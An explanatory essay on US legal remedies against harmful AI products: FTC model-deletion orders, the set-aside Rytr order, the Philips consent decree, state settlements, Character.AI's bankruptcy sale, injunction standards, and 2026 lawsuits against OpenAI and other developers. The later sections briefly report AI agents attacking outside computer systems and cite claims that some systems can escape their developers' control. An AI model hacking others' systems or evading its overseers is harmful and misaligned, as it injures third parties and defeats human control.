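The FTC must first find a breach of the law. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A model that helps people build weapons might be extremely dangerous even if its developer has not deceived or injured any consumer.

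FTC staff begin by collecting evidence, often through a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The agency sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, seeking documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). If staff think the company broke the law, they draft a complaint and usually negotiate a settlement. The commissioners vote on the settlement, publish it for 30 days of public comment, and vote again. This final stage took 82 days for Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool.

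The FTC cannot normally fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can seek fines under some other laws, including the children's privacy law, but then the case goes to a federal court. A company that refuses to settle can fight the case for years.

Once an order takes effect, the company must report on its compliance, keep records and tell the FTC about major changes to its business. Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app called Ever, had to report after one year. At a privacy group's request, the FTC promised to publish the report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

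### Three orders to delete a model

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy models it built with data it had no right to use. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up the profits of wrongdoing. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep most of the benefit in the model's weights. For this reason, Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes the remedy as a step beyond earlier penalties for misusing children's data.

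| | Everalbum (2021) | WW/Kurbo (2022) | Rite Aid (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Collected data from children as young as eight without parental permission | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves |
| What had to go | Photos from closed accounts, and models built with users' photos and videos | Children's data and any algorithms derived from it | Shoppers' images and any models derived from them |
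| Deadline for models | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Other main terms | Consent before using people's faces | $1.5 million penalty | Five-year ban on facial recognition |
| From start of conduct to settlement or order | About 4 years | More than 7 years | About 11 years |

Everalbum turned on face recognition by default in 2017, JD Supra reports. Most users could not switch it off, according to the FTC. The company then combined faces from users' photos with public images to develop software for its security business, Paravision. Because the photos had directly helped to make a commercial product, the FTC had good reason to demand that Everalbum delete the models as well as the data.

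Kurbo was a weight-loss app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The government filed the settlement in federal court on 16 February 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Settles with Weight Watchers in First Children's Privacy Case* (2022). The settlement included a model-deletion clause, although the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo used the children's data to train anything. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that model deletion could become a standard penalty even in cases that had nothing to do with a model. If Kurbo had no such models, the clause had no practical effect on it, but it gave the FTC a precedent to use against companies that have them.

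The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, comes closest to being about a faulty model. The FTC reported in *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) that the company's facial recognition system falsely tagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters in hundreds of stores. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, made sure the images were good enough or trained its employees properly. Deleting the old models would not have stopped Rite Aid from buying another bad system, so the ban on using the technology was probably the more important term.

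None of the three orders removed a harmful model when it was most widely used. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, according to JD Supra's *FTC Settles with Everalbum Over Misuse of Facial Recognition Technology*, and Paravision said it had already released a new model without Ever users' data. Rite Aid said it had stopped using face recognition more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began (Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*). The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, so the five-year ban will have no stores to apply to for most of its term.

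### Whether anyone can check that a model is gone

The main evidence that a company has deleted a model is its own statement. Everalbum had to give the FTC a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models. Investigators can ask for server logs and interview engineers, and a former employee may report a lie. These checks make cheating risky, but they cannot prove that no copy remains on a laptop or in a backup.

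Testing the company's new products is a limited way to check whether it deleted the old model and data. A model sometimes responds with unusual confidence to examples from its training data, so investigators could show it some of the unlawful photos and look for this pattern. A clear pattern would be good evidence that the company had kept the old model or data, but its absence would prove little, especially if the company had trained the model further.

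Outside assessors can help check a company's conduct after an order. The Rite Aid settlement requires independent third-party assessments, according to EPIC's *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*. An assessor who visits regularly can examine where a new model came from, which is easier to establish than that an old one was destroyed.

### Models derived from the deleted one

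The Kurbo order covered any model the company had developed even partly with the children's data. That includes a fine-tuned version of a deleted model, because most of its weights come from the original.

Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a company has its old model label a million lawful photos, then trains a new model on those labels. The new model contains none of the old weights and has never processed an unlawful photo, but its labels came from a model trained on unlawful photos. A court could reasonably conclude that the company developed the new model partly with the unlawful data. A model trained from scratch on lawful data would probably be allowed, even if the engineers reused the same code and what they learned from the first attempt.

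A deletion order may also fail to remove copies held by other companies. Rite Aid had to instruct its partners to delete the images and models they had received, but the settlement did not bind those partners. If Rite Aid had published the weights, it would have had no list of recipients to instruct.

### When little of the data was unlawful

Deletion may be far too severe for a general-purpose model, which learns from vast amounts of text and images. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training, and 0.1% of the data turns out to be unlawful. If all the data were equally valuable, the unlawful part would be worth about $100,000. Even if regulators catch only one such violation in ten, a fine of $1 million would remove the expected profit. Deleting the model would cost the developer 100 times as much as the fine, and users would lose a model trained almost entirely on lawful data.

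Some data is more valuable than other data, though. A few thousand hospital records may teach a model something it could not learn from the internet. A fine based on the company's gain also does not account for the harm to people whose privacy the company invaded, and a rich developer might treat the fine as the price of the data.

A middle course is to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. If the developer in the example used the unlawful data only in the last fifth of training, it could return to the checkpoint before that and repeat the rest for roughly $20 million. It could perhaps keep the old version in service for a few months while retraining. This would work only if the developer had kept the checkpoint and knew when it had used each set of data. If the data was mixed in from the beginning, the remaining options would be a fine or retraining from the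 start.

The FTC appears never to have forced a company to delete a leading general-purpose model. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the remedy was proportionate.

### Why the FTC set aside its Rytr order

The FTC can also cancel its own orders. Rytr's tool could write customer reviews, among many other things. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the feature was likely to be useful only for faking them. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any review-writing service. Two Republican commissioners dissented.

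One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, which had lasted 371 days. It was the agency's first such decision under the new policy (Inside Privacy).

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC gave mainly legal reasons for setting aside its order against Rytr. Rytr could be liable for giving customers a tool for deception if it wrote deceptive material itself, if the tool was inherently deceptive, or if Rytr knew or should have known that customers would use the tool illegally. The original complaint established none of these. In it, the FTC identified no published fake reviews and acknowledged that customers could use the tool for honest first drafts. Ferguson had argued in his dissent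 that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The FTC also found no adequate evidence of substantial injury, or that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits.

The lack of evidence that anyone had published a fake review is a serious weakness in the original case against Rytr. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil does not write thousands of detailed reviews on request. The order was also quite narrow, since Rytr could keep selling its other writing tools.

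The FTC normally has to tell a company why it wants to change an order and give it 30 days to respond. Rytr was happy to lose the ban and waived this right, so nobody in the proceeding had a reason to defend the ban. An order meant to restrict a product for many years therefore depended on who ran the agency. A consent decree is harder to undo because the government has to persuade a judge, who usually wants to see a significant change in the facts or the law.

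### A court order after a failed recall

The FDA turns to consent decrees when a company cannot or will not fix its products in the ordinary way. In June 2021 Philips Respironics recalled millions of machines that help people with sleep apnoea to breathe, because foam inside them could break down and users could inhale the particles. The FDA found that the company was not doing enough to tell patients, and in March 2022 ordered it to notify them. Many people waited a long time for a repair or replacement.

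A federal court entered a consent decree against Philips on 9 April 2024, almost three years after the recall began. Philips had to stop selling most new sleep and breathing machines in the United States until it met the decree's conditions, follow a plan for helping patients with recalled machines, and bring in independent experts to check its manufacturing. It could still service machines that patients already had, so they could continue treatment.

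The same approach could work well against a developer that keeps releasing faulty AI models, although the machines were not AI products. A recall covers only the versions that have the fault, whereas a decree can require outside tests before every future release, including any under a new name. The outside experts would also see records that a regulator might otherwise learn about only after an accident.

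A consent decree is a poor way to stop ongoing harm because it is slow. Some of the delay comes from negotiations, since a company has little reason to sign until it thinks the alternative will be worse. In the meantime, the government needs a faster measure, such as a recall or a preliminary injunction.

### Settlements with state attorneys general

State attorneys general can enforce state consumer-protection laws, and some have reached settlements over AI. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn hospitals about the product's limits. The settlement did not require Pieces to improve its model,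 but doctors who know the summaries may be wrong are more likely to check them.

In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over its lending models. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested them for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed to test the models and keep written controls on them. Regular testing can catch a fault in the next version as well as the current one.

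Neither company had to take a version out of service, and both settlements concerned fairly narrow products. States are now seeking broader changes to chatbots, mainly to protect children. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of making ChatGPT too agreeable, giving dangerous medical advice and misleading people about safety. They want money and changes to the chatbot, and some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

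OpenAI says it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, but it may still prefer to settle. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety. Eight separate cases could also produce eight different sets of requirements for one chatbot, which a joint settlement would avoid.

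### Character.AI's models in bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including therapists and figures from children's cartoons. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The company then voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the service. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, before the states had obtained any lasting order against it.

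A coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that a buyer could reverse the restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states asked for nine conditions on any sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them. The court did appoint a monitor to review the sale of users' data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

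The sale also raised the question behind model deletion orders, which is whether a company built its models with data it had no right to collect. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that Character.AI might have done so, and that the court should pause the sale until it found out. The chat histories came from more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)).

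The auction went ahead, and on 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform, including the AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The bidder was less than three weeks old. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge had made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder.

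Character.AI says the new owner is committed to its safety standards, and the sale lets users keep a service that many are attached to. But a promise from a new owner is weaker than an enforceable order. Jones's proposal risked reducing what creditors would recover, because a bankrupt AI business can lose value quickly while a court investigates. An early consent decree could have set rules for the models before anyone had to weigh the children's interests against the creditors'. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy when it settled with the FTC, and the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval (Murphy, in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*).

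### When a judge will act before trial

A preliminary injunction restricts a defendant while the case continues. The Supreme Court set out the usual federal test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over navy sonar that could injure whales. The plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it
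- an injunction is in the public interest

Harm is irreparable if money paid later could not make up for it, as with a death. The Court ruled for the navy and rejected a lower standard under which a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough. This makes the test hard to meet for AI disasters that have never happened, however terrible they would be.

An older approach treats the decision as a comparison of expected mistakes. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed granting a preliminary injunction if:

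**P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d**

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, H_p is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and H_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of proving that a chatbot is unlawfully dangerous. Waiting for trial would cause $100 million of harm, and a mistaken injunction would cost the developer $20 million. The expected harm is $30 million if the judge refuses the injunction (30% of $100 million) and $14 million if the judge grants it (70% of $20 million), so the formula favours granting it. Under the *Winter* test, the state would probably not get the injunction, because a 30% chance of winning is not "likely".

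Under the formula, a narrow request is easier to justify than a broad one. Keeping minors off a chatbot costs the developer much less than shutting it down, and may prevent most of the harm in a case about children.

When the evidence is strong, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the defendant. An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. That would be long enough to keep a faulty model offline while both sides prepared their evidence.

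### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The case moved to federal court, and the two sides spent much of the summer arguing over which court should hear it. In September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, and end misleading statements about the chatbot's safety. The state also objected to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to features that prolong conversations. As evidence, it cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

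Florida argued that Altman had practically endorsed the request by calling for slower development. Florida's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Such statements help show that the company knew about the risks, but they do not prove that it broke Florida's consumer law. Someone can also want all developers to slow down without wanting a court to stop only one of them.

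The request for age limits and honest advertising is closest to ordinary consumer protection and is specific enough for a judge to enforce. "Independent safeguards" would need much more detail, because OpenAI would have to know who could approve a model and what tests it had to pass. OpenAI could raise a free-speech defence against the demand about first-person language, and courts have not settled how far the US Constitution protects what a chatbot writes.

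Florida's courts often presume irreparable harm when the state is enforcing a law, which gives the state an advantage over a private plaintiff. But six weeks after Florida filed the motion, the judge had not ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, but the attacks by OpenAI's agents also gave it reason to pause. Because the pause is voluntary, OpenAI can decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

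### The November 2026 suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

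Congress has not yet given any official an express power to block a dangerous model, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. It lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff can use it to enforce many other laws. The nonprofits object to five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
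- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public health and safety.

The hacking claim looks strongest because computer break-ins are already illegal and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have carried them out. The companies will answer that they did not intend the attacks, and intent matters under many computer-crime laws. The claim against developing superintelligence looks weakest because no law appears to ban it. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that developing it is unfair, and the judge may think legislators should decide such a large question.

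Much of the complaint consists of warnings from the companies' own leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% risk that things go very badly. These statements make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy. But to grant an injunction, a judge needs evidence that a particular model will soon cause a particular harm, and forecasts about the future of AI don't show that.

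The nonprofits also face obstacles that a state would not. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, but a 2023 California Supreme Court decision allows an organisation to count staff time it had to divert to deal with the problem. If the nonprofits ask for a preliminary injunction, they would normally have to post security to cover the companies' losses in case the injunction proves to have been wrongly granted. For a freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers, the security could be more than they can pay.

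By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. If such an agreement is illegal, a court order might be one of the few lawful ways for the companies to slow down together, although it would not bind their competitors abroad.

Swenson describes a request to stop new models. Even if the court granted it in full, a faulty version could remain in service unless the court also ordered the developer to withdraw it.
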